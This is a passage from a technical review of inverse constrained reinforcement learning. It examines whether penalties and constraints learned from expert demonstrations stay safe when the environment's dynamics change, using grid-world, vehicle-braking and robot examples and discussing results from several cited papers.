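However, the objection applies to a penalty that matches the expert's true penalty, which demonstrations in one environment do not determine. From the detour, the learner can infer only that the expert's penalty is at least 1.71. If it were 5, the expert would stay on the slow detour, since the shortcut would be worth only 4. A learner that had stored a penalty of 2 would still go through h. So even when the expert is making a trade-off, a penalty that is just large enough for the source environment may be far too small for the target.

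Mistakes by the expert can help narrow down the penalty. If the expert is noisy in the way the maximum-entropy model assumes, one with a penalty of 2 would take the detour ten times in a row only about once in 270 attempts. Ten detours in a row would therefore be strong evidence against a penalty that low. They would be almost no evidence against a penalty of 10, at which the expert would take ten detours in a row more than 99% of the time. The inference also depends on the amount of noise. With a tenth of the noise, an expert with a penalty of 2 would take ten detours in a row about 59% of the time.

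Watching the expert in a second environment is more informative. An expert who crosses h when the detour is slow cannot be obeying a hard constraint, and must have a penalty between 1.71 and 3.52. An expert who takes the slow detour has either a hard constraint or a penalty of at least 3.52. More environments can raise this lower limit, but if the expert never crosses, we cannot distinguish a very high penalty from a hard constraint with any finite number of environments.

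Yue and colleagues assume that the learner sees one expert in one environment, so it cannot make this comparison. Villin and colleagues study a learner that can observe the expert under several dynamics. Their method first observes the expert once under each of the available dynamics, then chooses the dynamics that should most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. They prove a bound on the number of demonstrations needed for the inferred reward to transfer to any dynamics, and the rate in this bound does not depend on how many dynamics are available. If the expert avoids h because of a finite penalty in its reward, such a method could measure that penalty instead of assuming its size.

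Without that extra evidence, the designer has to weigh the two possible mistakes. Suppose the designer is 90% sure that the expert was acting on a penalty of 2, and sees a 10% chance that the expert was obeying a ban on something that does damage D. With the slow detour, going through h gains 3.52 in reward and does expected damage of 1.8 + 0.1D, so it is worthwhile only if D is less than about 17. The designer could reasonably let the agent cross if h might be a patch of rough floor, but a 10% chance of a ban is enough reason to enforce one if h might be a place where people walk.

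## Carrying over the learned cost and solving for the multiplier again

A learner that finds a cost by IRL can use it in a constraint and solve for a new multiplier in the target environment, rather than keep it as a fixed penalty. Hugessen and colleagues recommend this for transfer, and conclude that "there is no loss in the transferability of the constraint". Yue and colleagues instead tested reward correction, which they define as adding the correction term, unchanged, to the target's reward.

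### Learning a cost and using it

How a learner finds a cost and how it uses the cost in the target are separate choices, which gives four combinations.

| How the learner found the cost | Used as a fixed penalty | Used as a constraint with a new multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| IRL | Reward correction, as tested by Yue and colleagues | Proposal by Hugessen and colleagues |
| ICRL | Cost and source multiplier both kept | Transfer tests by Anwar and colleagues and Yue and colleagues |

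Yue and colleagues compared the top left cell with the bottom right one in their experiments, so they changed both choices at once. Their theorem on when a correction term fails concerns only how the learner uses the term. If a learner ran ICRL in the grid and then kept its source multiplier, it would also store a penalty of 2 for entering h and walk through the hazard in the same environments.

Suppose IRL has found the penalty of 2 in the source, with no cost anywhere else. In the target, the learner treats this penalty as a cost function and requires the expected cost to be zero. Any chance of entering h violates this constraint, so the agent takes the detour even when it is slow.

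To find this policy, the learner can multiply the learned cost by a new multiplier κ, which makes the total penalty 2κ. With the slow detour, the exactness threshold is 3.52, so κ must be at least 1.76. Keeping the penalty fixed means setting κ to 1 in every environment.

| Dynamics | Threshold w* | Smallest adequate κ | Route with κ fixed at 1 | Route under the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
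| Source | 1.71 | 0.86 | Detour | Detour |
| Slow detour | 3.52 | 1.76 | Shortcut | Detour |
| Fast detour | 0.90 | 0.45 | Detour | Detour |
| Shortcut rarely meets h | 8.55 | 4.28 | Shortcut | Detour |

If IRL had stopped at a penalty of 1.8 instead of 2, the values of κ would be slightly higher and the last column would be the same.

### Recovering the constraint without the source multiplier

In their survey, Liu and colleagues doubt that this approach is simpler than learning the constraint directly, though they consider it worth studying. IRL finds the combined reward r − λ*c, where λ* is the optimal multiplier in the source. They argue that a learner needs λ* to extract c, and that finding λ* amounts to solving the original constrained problem.

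Because r is known, the learner can subtract the combined reward from it to get the product λ*c. This doesn't give λ and c separately, but the learner doesn't need them separately if the constraint is hard and the cost is non-negative. In that case, a policy is safe if it never takes a costly action, and multiplying the cost by a positive number doesn't change which actions are costly.

A soft constraint needs a budget in the same units as the learned cost. The learner can get one by measuring the expert's own cost under the learned function. The condition

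J(π, λ*c) ≤ J(π_E, λ*c)

is the same as J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c), because λ* multiplies both sides. Kim and colleagues already set the budget this way when they learn from a single task.

For example, suppose the expert in the source grid has a budget of 0.2 and takes the shortcut one time in five. IRL finds a penalty of 1.71 for entering h. With this penalty as the cost, the expert's average cost is 0.2 × 1.71 = 0.342, which becomes the budget. In the target with the slow detour, a policy that stays within 0.342 enters h at most 0.2 times on average, as the true constraint requires. The learner's new multiplier is 3.52/1.71, or about 2.06.

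In the source, this conversion works for any correction term that IRL finds. Let ĉ be the learned penalty. Since the expert is optimal for the reward r − ĉ, every policy π satisfies

J(π, r) − J(π, ĉ) ≤ J(π_E, r) − J(π_E, ĉ).

If π also has no more learned cost than the expert, then J(π, r) cannot exceed J(π_E, r). The expert is therefore optimal for the constrained problem with cost ĉ and the expert's own cost as the budget. The proof never uses λ*, so the survey's objection does not rule out the conversion. However, the learner still has to solve a constrained optimisation problem in the target.

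### What the conversion requires

The learner has to know the reward. If it subtracts the wrong r, the error becomes part of the cost.

The constraint also has to be active in the source, meaning the expert would have behaved differently without it. Suppose the source is the environment where the shortcut rarely enters h, and the budget is 0.2. The expert can take the shortcut every time, so λ* is zero and the learned cost may be zero everywhere. In an environment where the shortcut always enters h, the learner would then take it every time and incur five times the true budget. ICRL has the same weakness, because the expert's behaviour contains no evidence of a constraint.

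The learner needs enough demonstrations to measure the budget. If an expert randomly takes the shortcut one time in five, there is about an 11% chance that ten demonstrations include no visit to h. The learner would then infer a budget of zero, which is safe but stricter than the true one.

The sign of the learned function also matters. An IRL learner could explain the source behaviour with a bonus of 2 for entering the detour's first cell, which is a cost of −2. The expert's learned cost is then −2, and using it as the budget correctly rules out the shortcut in the source. With the slow detour, however, the agent needs two attempts on average to enter that cell, so discounting reduces the expected bonus to 1.82. If the agent can collect the bonus only once, no policy meets the budget. Hugessen and colleagues recommend keeping the learned function positive, partly to improve transfer.

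Their improved algorithm pushes the cost towards zero only on the expert's path, so stray costs can remain elsewhere, and these matter more for a hard constraint than for a penalty. If the network assigns a cost of 0.01 to a harmless cell, a fixed penalty will barely change the learner's behavior, but a learner with a budget of zero will treat the cell as forbidden. Solving for a new multiplier makes the scale of the cost irrelevant, but it also makes small errors matter as much as large ones. A designer can ignore costs below some cutoff, but the right cutoff again depends on the scale. Even without such errors, as Qadri and colleagues argue, where a learner puts the cost can depend on the source dynamics.

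### Why several tasks need several multipliers

The proof that IRL can replace ICRL merges λ and c into one function, which works because there is only one λ. Suppose instead that a learner observes experts in K tasks with different rewards but a shared constraint. Kim and colleagues then use one cost and a separate multiplier for each task:

max over c, min over π₁, …, π_K, max over λ₁, …, λ_K ≥ 0 of Σₖ [ J(π_Eᵏ, rₖ − λₖc) − J(πₖ, rₖ − λₖc) ].

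A single merged penalty cannot equal λ₁c, λ₂c and the other products at once if the multipliers differ and c is not zero.

The same problem arises when one penalty is used for several environments. With a budget of 0.2, the optimal multipliers in the grid are 1.71 in the source and 3.52 with the slow detour. Any penalty in between is too large for the source and too small for the slow detour. A hard constraint is easier to enforce with a single penalty, because every penalty above 3.52 works in both environments, though a third environment might need a larger one.

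*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* proves that in some cases no shared penalty of any form works, even if the dynamics never change and the learner knows the rewards. The proof uses one state, two actions and a discount factor of zero. The constraints allow the agent to take each action at most half the time, so it must choose each with probability one half. In one task both actions earn 1, and in the other the first earns 0 and the second earns 1. Choosing evenly is optimal only if both actions are worth the same after the penalty. The first task requires equal penalties on the two actions, while the second requires the penalty on the second action to be larger by 1. Kim and colleagues point out that this result does not apply to their method, which scales the cost differently for each task.

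The same paper tested a shared penalty on 10×10 grids with 20 goals and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times. A random action replaced the agent's choice 20% of the time in the source environment and never in the target. The penalty did not keep agents within the limits in either environment, so the test does not show how much harm the new dynamics caused. The paper's own method, CoCoRL, was safe in both. It allows only policies whose average behaviour is a mixture of what the experts did, and it solves a new constrained problem in each environment.

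In a driving simulator, CoCoRL and an IRL method learned from cars turning left or right at a junction and then had to drive straight on. The IRL penalty led to many more violations in the new task than in the old one. According to the paper, this was probably because the penalty was no longer the right size. CoCoRL remained safe in the new task, and also when aggressive drivers replaced the cautious ones at the junction. When it could not find a safe policy that made progress, it fell back on a controller that stopped before the junction.

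### Learning one constraint from several tasks

Kim and colleagues wanted a less restrictive constraint than CoCoRL's, which they criticised for making the learner replay what experts had already done. Their method repeats two steps:

1. For each task, solve the constrained problem with the current cost, which gives a policy and a multiplier for that task.
2. Choose a new cost function that charges the learners as much as possible relative to the experts, averaged over all tasks, while keeping every expert within the budget.

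The budget is zero in every task because a new task has no expert whose cost the learner could measure. The learner carries over the cost function and discards the multipliers.

The test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls in the simulator, but each step inside a wall had a cost of 1 that was hidden from the learner. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal along the right-hand edge. The learner matched the experts' reward and violations within one round and recovered the walls after further rounds. The table gives cell counts from the paper's maps, which divide the maze into 36 wall cells and 64 open ones.

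| Data used for the constraint | Wall cells found | Open cells marked as wall |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 36 | 15 |
| Ten tasks, learned separately and averaged | 36 | 16 |
| Ten tasks, learned separately, forbidding whatever any of them forbids | 36 | 33 |
| Ten tasks, learned together | 36 | 0 |

The constraint from one task would have blocked seven of the ten goals. All its errors were overly cautious, and changing the multiplier could not have corrected them, because a hard constraint forbids a marked cell however the cost is scaled.

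The maze tasks shared the same dynamics, so the experiment shows that varied tasks help locate a constraint but does not test that constraint under new dynamics. Kim and colleagues also proved that, with enough tasks drawn from the same distribution, a learner will on average be nearly as safe in new tasks as the experts. Recovering an arbitrary cost function exactly is much harder, and their condition for it requires as many distinct experts as there are state-action pairs.

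A designer who already knows the form of the constraint needs less data. Kim and colleagues ran two single-task tests, restricting the learned constraint to a speed limit in one and a straight boundary on position in the other. The learned speed limit was within 0.006 of the true value of 0.75, and the slope of the boundary was correct to three decimal places.

### Separating the constraint from an unknown reward

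In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, Jang, Song and Park (2023) used IRL to learn a cost and then enforced it with a new multiplier, a year before Hugessen and colleagues proposed doing so. Jang and colleagues also dropped the assumption that the learner knows the task reward, so the designer only lists the features it may depend on, such as the distance to a goal.

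Their method first infers the expert's total reward. Among the task rewards the designer allows, it then finds the one whose policy is closest to the policy for the total reward. The cost is this task reward minus the total reward. In the target, the designer supplies a new task reward, and the learner finds a new policy and multiplier. The limit is the highest cost of any single step in the demonstrations, which solves the problem of scale much as using the expert's average cost does for a soft constraint.

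In one simulated test, an agent had to move a tray to a goal without letting the object on it tilt by more than 15 degrees. Jang and colleagues trained their method on 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, then tested it in 6,000 set-ups, many with new objects. A new object changes the dynamics because it responds differently when the tray moves. With new objects, the method succeeded in up to 89.1% of trials, and its success rate was up to 72% higher than the next best method's, by Anwar and colleagues.

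The competing method also used constrained reinforcement learning in the new set-ups, so the multiplier does not explain the difference. Jang and colleagues attribute it to the other methods' learned costs, which still contained parts of the original task. In a separate test, their own learned cost had almost no correlation with the true task reward, while the other methods' costs correlated strongly with it.

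The method has a similar risk. If the expert values something that is not on the designer's list, such as a smooth ride, this preference becomes part of the learned cost, and the learner enforces it as a constraint.

### Transfer from one robot to two others

In their transfer experiment, Anwar and colleagues directly tested a learned constraint under new dynamics. The source robot was the four-legged Ant, which earned reward for the distance it moved in any direction. Moving backwards was easier, but the expert never went beyond x = −3. The learner received 45 demonstrations of 500 steps each.

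One target was the same robot, Ant, with the motors of two legs disabled. The reward and the forbidden region did not change, so only the dynamics differed. The other target was Point, a simpler robot that earned reward for circling the starting point at a distance of 10 units, and this path crosses the forbidden region. Point's body has little in common with Ant's, so Anwar and colleagues retrained the constraint for this test using only Ant's position. In both targets they kept the learned constraint fixed and trained a new policy and multiplier, with five random seeds.

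The comparison included GACL, a method without a multiplier that is based on GAIL, a well-known algorithm for imitating an expert. Hugessen and colleagues later used GACL as a baseline too. In the transfer test, Anwar and colleagues enforced GACL's learned cost as a constraint with a new multiplier, so this was an early test of what Hugessen and colleagues later proposed.

| Constraint learned by | Result in the source | Violations in both targets | Reward in both targets |
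|---|---|---|---|
| ICRL | Expert level | Near zero | Expert level |
| GAIL-based method | Expert level | Zero | Below an agent trained without a constraint |
| Simple classifier | Much worse | Zero | Below an agent trained without a constraint |

The GAIL-based method failed because its agents were too cautious. They earned less reward than an agent that ignored the constraint, even though entering the forbidden region ended the episode. The method had performed as well as ICRL in the source environment, so good behaviour there did not show that it had assigned the cost to the right places.

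This result counts against only one way of learning a cost without a multiplier. The ICRL method also included a term that encouraged it to forbid as little as possible, which may account for part of its advantage. None of these papers tested the cost learned by Hugessen and colleagues' improved algorithm as a constraint in a new environment. None compared the two ways of using the same learned cost under changed dynamics either, which would show how much of the benefit comes from the new multiplier.

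### The price of solving again

A learner with a fixed penalty also has to train a new policy in each target environment, so the extra work is finding the multiplier. Kim and colleagues needed 1 million simulated steps to solve a single constrained problem with the speed limit and 2 million with the position limit. They note that constrained training can take more computation than ordinary reinforcement learning. To keep the multiplier from swinging too far, they adjusted it with a controller that also responds to how fast the cost is changing.

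The reduction by Hugessen and colleagues removes the multiplier while the agent learns the cost, but to transfer that cost, they propose solving for the multiplier again in every target environment.

The agent may also break the constraint while the multiplier is still adapting. In the grid with the slow detour, a learner that starts κ at zero and raises it by 0.5 each round goes through h for four rounds before it switches to the detour. If it starts at κ = 1, which reproduces the source penalty, it goes through h for two rounds. If it starts at 5, it would avoid h from the first round, as long as it already knows the value of each route. Under a hard constraint, a high starting value does no harm here because a safe route exists. Under a soft constraint, the agent would give up some reward until κ came down.

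Training in a simulator makes these violations harmless, but the simulator has to reproduce the target's dynamics. If the detour is faster in the simulator than in the real environment, the learner may settle on too small a multiplier, and further training in the real environment with that multiplier could lead the agent back through h.

Training on the real system avoids this error, but the violations then happen in the real world. Jang and colleagues trained a robot arm for two hours to carry an object on a tray. Whenever the object tipped by more than 90 degrees, six times the permitted angle, a motorised mechanism put it back. Such failures are acceptable when the object is a 3D-printed block, but not when a car has to learn a new multiplier on an icy road.

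## When the inferred constraint itself depends on the dynamics

Solving for a new multiplier changes how heavily the agent weighs a cost, but not which states and actions have one. If the source dynamics led the learner to put the cost in the wrong place, the agent keeps that mistake under the target dynamics. Qadri and colleagues argue that this can happen even with a perfect algorithm and unlimited data.

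### Why safe demonstrations do not reveal the failure set

A careful driver's demonstrations avoid the failure set, where the car has hit a tree, and the rest of that set's backward reachable tube, where nothing the driver does can prevent a crash.

Lemma 4.1 in the 2025 paper compares an expert who must never enter the failure set with one who must never enter the tube. Both maximise the same objective under the same dynamics. The lemma states that the two problems have the same solutions, for two reasons:

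1. The failure set is part of the tube, so a policy that avoids the tube also avoids the failure set.
2. A policy that entered the tube would go on to fail, so a policy that avoids the failure set never enters the tube.

The two constraints allow exactly the same policies, whatever the reward, so demonstrations of more tasks cannot distinguish them unless the dynamics also change. The second step needs some care if there are disturbances such as wind, because the tube includes every state from which the worst possible disturbance would cause failure. An expert who faced milder disturbances might pass through it without failing.

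Suppose the source grid has another cell u, on a wet slope, from which every move slides into the hazard h. The rules "never enter h" and "never enter u or h" then permit the same policies in the source. In the target, the slope is dry, and the agent can reach the goal through u in three moves without entering h, for a return of 8.10. A learner that stored the first rule takes this route, but one that stored the second takes the detour for 7.29, whatever the multiplier.

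### Why the learner finds the tube

The lemma shows that the data fit both sets. Theorem 4.2 shows that a common type of algorithm selects the tube. The learner starts with no cost and trains a policy on the known reward plus an entropy bonus. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the states this policy visits from those the expert visits. The best classifier assigns each state the cost

ĉ(s) = log[ ρ₀(s) / ρ_E(s) ],

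where ρ₀(s) and ρ_E(s) measure how often the learner and the expert visit s. The unconstrained learner visits every state at least occasionally. The expert, who also receives an entropy bonus, visits every state outside the tube and none inside it. The ratio is therefore infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else, so one round of training is enough to identify the tube exactly.

The proof assumes exact training and a cost function that can take any value, including infinity. It also assumes an expert who reaches every safe state. If a hazard surrounded a harmless cell, the expert would never visit that cell, and the classifier would give it an infinite cost, just like the hazard. Demonstrations of several tasks make the coverage assumption easier to meet, because the experts only have to reach every safe state as a group.

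Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car whose state is its position and heading. The car moved forward at 0.6 unless the driver changed its speed, and a disturbance could push it at up to 0.6 along each axis. In the agile version, the driver could change the speed by up to 1.5 and turn at a rate of up to 1.5. In the less agile version, both limits were 0.7. The agile car could therefore reverse at 0.9, faster than any disturbance could push it, while the less agile car could reverse at only 0.1.

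For each car, experts gave about 200 demonstrations of driving around a circular obstacle of radius 1, with different starts and goals. The researchers ran five rounds of Kim and colleagues' multi-task method. The learner's cost function had values between −1 and 1, and they counted a state as unsafe if its cost exceeded 0.6. They also computed the true tubes with a numerical solver, dividing each of the three state variables into 200 steps.

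The true tube was larger for the less agile car, and each learned set resembled its car's tube. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the demonstrations. The evidence for the resemblance is mostly visual. They also plot accuracy, precision and recall over three random seeds, but they describe these scores as a comparison with the tubes in the text and with the failure set in the caption. They did not train either car with the other's constraint, so they support their conclusions about transfer only by argument.

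They also point out that most earlier work used agile systems, which can steer away or stop almost at once. For such systems, the tube is hardly larger than the failure set. This may help explain why the constraint that Anwar and colleagues learned from the walking robot Ant also worked on two other robots.

### Braking distances

Suppose a car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and a heavy truck at 4. A vehicle travelling at speed v and braking at b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so at 20 metres per second the car needs 25 metres and the truck 50. The car's tube for hitting an obstacle contains every combination of speed and distance at which the obstacle is closer than v²/16. For the truck, the limit is v²/8.

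A constraint learned from the car therefore permits states in which the truck is certain to crash. This does no harm if the learner plans a new policy with the truck's dynamics and looks far enough ahead. For example, a truck that braked from 40 metres would break the car's rule 10 metres from the obstacle, while still moving at 12.6 metres per second. The planner would reject this policy and start braking at 50 metres.

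| Vehicle | Constraint learned from | Distance the planner keeps at 20 m/s | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Car | 25 m | 25 m |
| Truck | Car | 50 m | 50 m |
| Truck | Truck | 50 m | 50 m |
| Car | Truck | 50 m | 25 m |

Qadri and colleagues agree that transfer is harmless if the source vehicle is so agile that its tube equals the failure set. They also conclude that the new policy will be too cautious when the source is moderately agile and the target is less agile, but this contradicts their assumptions. If the source car can do everything the target truck can, then whenever the car can't avoid a crash from some state, neither can the truck. Avoiding the car's tube therefore excludes no state from which the truck could have stayed safe, as the second row of the table shows.

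The smaller set becomes dangerous if the agent checks it without planning ahead. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses a learned set to label states for a safety filter, which changes a controller's actions only when they would be unsafe. To save computation during training, the method can choose actions by checking only whether the state one time step later is in the learned set. This check requires the tube of the vehicle being controlled. If a truck used the car's set, it could continue at 20 metres per second until the obstacle was 25 metres away, and would then hit it at about 14 metres per second. A larger multiplier would not prevent the crash, because by then no action could. The paper trained and tested its filters under the same dynamics, so the problem did not arise there.

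Planning does not help when the constraint is transferred in the opposite direction, from the truck to the car. At 20 metres per second, a car with the truck's constraint has to keep 50 metres away, twice the distance it needs, whatever the multiplier.

### How shaping hides a dependence on the dynamics

A learner can also assign costs that are equivalent in the source but not in the target. Let V be any function that gives each state a number, and define a new cost

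c̃(s,a) = c(s,a) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over next states s′. In matrix notation the added term is (E − γP)V, where E copies each state's value to all its actions. This is potential shaping. Along a trajectory in the source, the added terms have the expected sum

V(s₀) − γV(s₁) + γV(s₁) − γ²V(s₂) + … = V(s₀).

All terms after the first cancel, so every policy's expected cost shifts by the same amount, the average of V over the starting states. This shift doesn't change the ranking of policies by cost or the difference between any policy's cost and the expert's.

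In the target, the agent's next state follows P′, but the stored cost still contains P. The terms no longer cancel, and the shift becomes

V(s₀) + γ E′[ Σₜ γᵗ Σ (P′ − P)(s′|sₜ,aₜ) V(s′) ],

where E′ is the average under the target dynamics and the inner sum again runs over s′. The shift now depends on how often a policy takes actions whose consequences have changed.

For example, let V be 2 at the start of the grid and 0 everywhere else. Shaping then adds a cost of 2 to any move out of the start, on top of the cost of 1 for entering h. In the source, both routes leave the start once, so both incur the same extra cost. With the slow detour, the agent needs two attempts on average to leave the start by that route, and each attempt adds 2.

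| Dynamics | True cost of shortcut | True cost of detour | Shaped cost of shortcut | Shaped cost of detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Slow detour | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3.64 |

The shaped cost now makes the hazardous route look safer. If the learner uses the expert's source cost of 2 as its budget, neither route meets it in the target. An agent that could stand still would do so forever, at a cost of 0.2 per step and 2 in total. If the learner recalculated the shaping term with P′, the cost of each attempt at the slow move would fall to 1.1 and the detour would again cost 2. But a learner that has only the final costs can't do this, because it doesn't know which part of them is shaping.

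Shaping can also move a penalty from a harm to the mistake that caused it, earlier in the tube. Suppose sliding from u into h carries a penalty of 1. Setting V(u) = −1 and V = 0 elsewhere removes that penalty and adds one of 0.9 for entering u, which equals the original penalty's discounted value at entry. When the slope is dry, entering u still carries the 0.9 penalty, although no harm follows.

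Yue and colleagues' general formula for an inferred cost contains this term, with V_c in place of V. Setting V_c to zero removes the term only for hard constraints, so under soft constraints a cost that fits the expert perfectly may still depend on the source dynamics.

### What transfer requires of an inferred reward

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour worked out how much of this ambiguity a learner has to remove when it knows the constraints and infers the reward. Their theorem does not cover inferred constraints, although costs have the same shaping ambiguity as rewards.

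They require every reward that fits the expert to lead to the same behaviour in the target. Their Theorem 4.12 covers transfer to all dynamics within some distance of the source, however small, and to all possible budgets. This transfer succeeds if and only if every reward that fits the expert equals the true one up to a constant. The theorem assumes Slater's condition, a realisable reward and a regulariser, such as entropy, that makes the expert give every action some probability.

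The proof uses two sets of dynamics near the source under which only constant shaping terms remain harmless. A shaping term built from one set of transition probabilities does not generally cancel under another. Constant terms still cancel because they correspond to giving every state the same V, and next-state probabilities always sum to one. With more than one state and no restriction on the reward function, non-constant shaping terms always exist, so this kind of transfer fails.

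*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2024)* reaches a similar conclusion for a wide range of models of how an expert's behaviour depends on reward. Many of these models leave the reward too ambiguous to guarantee transfer, even if the dynamics change by an arbitrarily small amount. A small change need not cause a large loss, though, and a learner can sometimes avoid the problem by considering only a limited set of reward functions.

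Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a test for whether such a limit is strong enough. Suppose every candidate reward is a weighted sum of features, which form the columns of a matrix Φ. Let Ξ = [E − γP, Ψ] contain all the shaping directions in the source and the known safety costs Ψ. The learner can identify the reward exactly if

rank[Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ.

The condition means that no nonzero combination of reward features equals a combination of shaping terms and safety costs. A designer can check this on a computer, but only if they know the dynamics and constraints.

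The safety costs appear in the condition because, when a constraint is active, the expert's behavior doesn't reflect the full reward. In one of the paper's examples, an expert with an entropy bonus chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. It may take the better action at most 75% of the time, and it does so exactly 75% of the time. An ordinary IRL learner that ignores this limit infers that the rewards differ by only ln 3, or about 1.10. Without the limit, the expert takes the better action 88% of the time, but an agent with the inferred reward still takes it 75% of the time.

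The researchers also tested transfer on a 36-cell grid, where 10% of moves ended in a random neighbouring cell. The expert had to limit how often it visited two restricted areas. They compared learners that could place reward only in the 20 edge cells, which satisfies the rank condition, with learners that could place it in any cell, which does not. They gave each learner the expert's exact behaviour, then measured how much return its policy lost with the limits in place and with them removed.

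| Method | Cells that may have reward | Loss with limits | Loss without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL with known constraints | 20 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| IRL with known constraints | 36 | Almost zero | 0.0017 |
| IRL without constraints | 20 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| IRL without constraints | 36 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

Knowing the constraints made far more difference than satisfying the rank condition. The learner in the last row explained the expert's behavior fairly well by putting penalties into the reward, but those penalties remained after the limits were removed. The test changed only the budgets, so it supports the part of the theorem about constraints but does not show how much a change in dynamics would worsen the results.

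### A soft constraint that fails when only the dynamics change

Yue and colleagues describe a case in which an inferred cost becomes unsafe even though the reward, budget and true cost stay the same. In their two-cell-wide grid, the direct route to the goal passes through a risky cell halfway up. Entering that cell has a true cost of 1, and the budget is 0.8 in the same discounted units, so the expert goes around. The learner infers a cost of 0.85, which also exceeds the budget and so explains the expert's choice.

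In the target, the move into the risky cell succeeds only 90% of the time and otherwise takes the agent to the safe column.

| Environment | Cost counted by the learner | True cost | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.85 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Target | 0.765 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The learner calculates a cost of 0.765 for the direct route, which is within the budget, so it takes that route even though the true cost of 0.9 is over the budget. Solving for the multiplier again does not help, because the inferred constraint no longer restricts the agent and its correct multiplier is therefore zero.

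If the move succeeds with probability q, the direct route is acceptable only when q is at most 0.8, but the learner accepts it whenever q is at most 0.8/0.85, or about 0.94. The learner is therefore unsafe when q is between these two values. A larger inferred cost would narrow the gap, and one above 1 would make the learner too cautious.

The example depends on an expert who commits to a single route, which Yue and colleagues assume for soft constraints. An expert who could mix routes would take the direct one 80% of the time, and the learner could use that expert's average cost, 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68, as its budget. In the target, the learner would then take the direct route at most 0.68/0.765, or 89%, of the time, which is also the limit under the true constraint. The original learner failed because it combined a cost on its own scale with a budget on the true scale.

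If the expert never took the direct route, the measured budget would be zero. The learner would be safe in every target where it can avoid the risky cell, but it would reject the direct route even when q was low enough to make it acceptable.

### A bound on the loss from transfer

In their Theorem 5.7, Yue and colleagues bound the harm from an imperfect cost function when the true constraint is the same in both environments. They consider an expert who follows the true constraint in the target, and ask how far this expert's behaviour falls short of the best possible if they score it with the inferred cost. A large gap means that the inferred cost penalises acceptable behaviour. The gap is at most

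ε = (2/η) × max{ ½ d₁² sin²θ, 2ε₁/σ }.

The bound depends on the following quantities:

- d₁ is the distance between the true and inferred costs, after removing any difference that is only shaping under the target dynamics.
- θ is the largest principal angle between the shaping terms of the source and those of the target. It is zero if the dynamics are the same, and grows as shaping terms that cancel in one environment fail to cancel in the other.
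- ε₁ is the gap under the source dynamics, but with the target's reward and multiplier.
- η and σ are constants that depend on the size of the environment, the discount factor, the weight on entropy and how thoroughly agents explore.

So the harm is limited if either the cost estimate is good or the dynamics barely change. But the constants make the bound very loose. For a 7×7 grid with eight actions, a discount factor of 0.7, an entropy weight of 1 and penalised rewards of at most 1, the theorem multiplies ε₁ by more than 10¹⁵, even if the agent is equally likely to start in any cell. The theorem explains which differences matter, but a designer could not use it to approve a transfer.

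The exploration assumption is also strong, because it requires every policy to visit every state that has a cost-free action, with at least some minimum frequency. The running example doesn't meet this condition if the agent always starts in the same cell, because a policy that takes the shortcut never visits the detour. It would meet the condition if the starting cell were random, since every policy would then start in each cell some of the time.

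The theorem has two further problems. First, its proof compares rewards after subtracting the weighted costs, so errors in the inferred cost should have a larger effect in a target environment that needs a larger multiplier. The formula for d₁ omits the multiplier, when it should scale the cost error in proportion to it. Second, Yue and colleagues present the result for hard constraints, but no finite multiplier can enforce a hard constraint on an agent with an entropy bonus like the one they use. The bound makes more sense for soft constraints.

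### Constraints that no policy can satisfy

Qadri and colleagues assume that at least one policy in the target satisfies the transferred constraint. There may be none, either because the true constraint is impossible to meet or because the learned one is too strict. No policy can prevent a crash when a truck is 40 metres from an obstacle and moving at 20 metres per second. A car in the same state can stop in time, but a constraint learned from the truck counts that state as a violation.

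When no policy satisfies the constraint, the dual problem has no solution. Suppose, as before, that an agent taking the detour in the grid slips into h one time in a hundred, but that it cannot stand still. The detour's penalised return is then 7.31 − 0.01λ. A learner with a budget of zero keeps raising λ because the cost never reaches zero, so this return falls without limit. The agent behaves reasonably, taking the detour once λ is large enough, but λ never converges and training may become unstable.

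One solution is to find the lowest cost that any policy can achieve in the target, set the budget slightly above it, and then maximise reward. In this example the lowest cost is 0.01. A finite optimal multiplier exists again, because some policy now has a cost strictly below the budget. This works when the constraint is correct but has become impossible to meet. If the learned constraint is wrong, the agent minimises the wrong cost. With the shaped cost in the earlier example, an agent that could not stand still would choose the shortcut, because the shortcut has the lower learned cost of 3.

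### Attempts to remove or allow for the dependence

Observing experts under different dynamics can remove some of the ambiguity. A shaping term that cancels in two environments must satisfy the equations of both, so fewer such terms are possible. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest learning rewards from several experts this way because a designer may not know enough to check their rank condition for a single expert.

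For constraints, Qadri and colleagues propose learning a set of unsafe states under each of several dynamics and keeping only the states that all the sets share. The failure set remains because it belongs to every tube, but other states can remain too. With the car and the truck, the shared states are the car's tube, so the learner would still forbid 25 metres at 20 metres per second. The method recovers the failure set only if, from each state outside it, at least one observed system could have escaped. It also makes missed hazards more likely, because a dangerous state disappears from the result if any one learner fails to mark it.

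They also suggest using features that do not depend on the dynamics. For example, a learner given only a vehicle's position cannot forbid a combination of speed and distance. A truck that sometimes drives slowly up to the obstacle shows that the positions nearby are safe, so the learner is more likely to identify the obstacle itself as the constraint. The designer must know in advance that the real constraint concerns position, because a learner with only these features could not represent a speed limit.

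Errors in a model of the source dynamics can also distort the inferred constraint. In their October 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues consider constraints whose form is known, such as a boundary at an unknown position, and prove that a small error in the dynamics model's parameters moves the inferred constraint by an amount roughly proportional to the error. The proof requires a smooth model and a well-behaved solution, and the factor of proportionality may be large.

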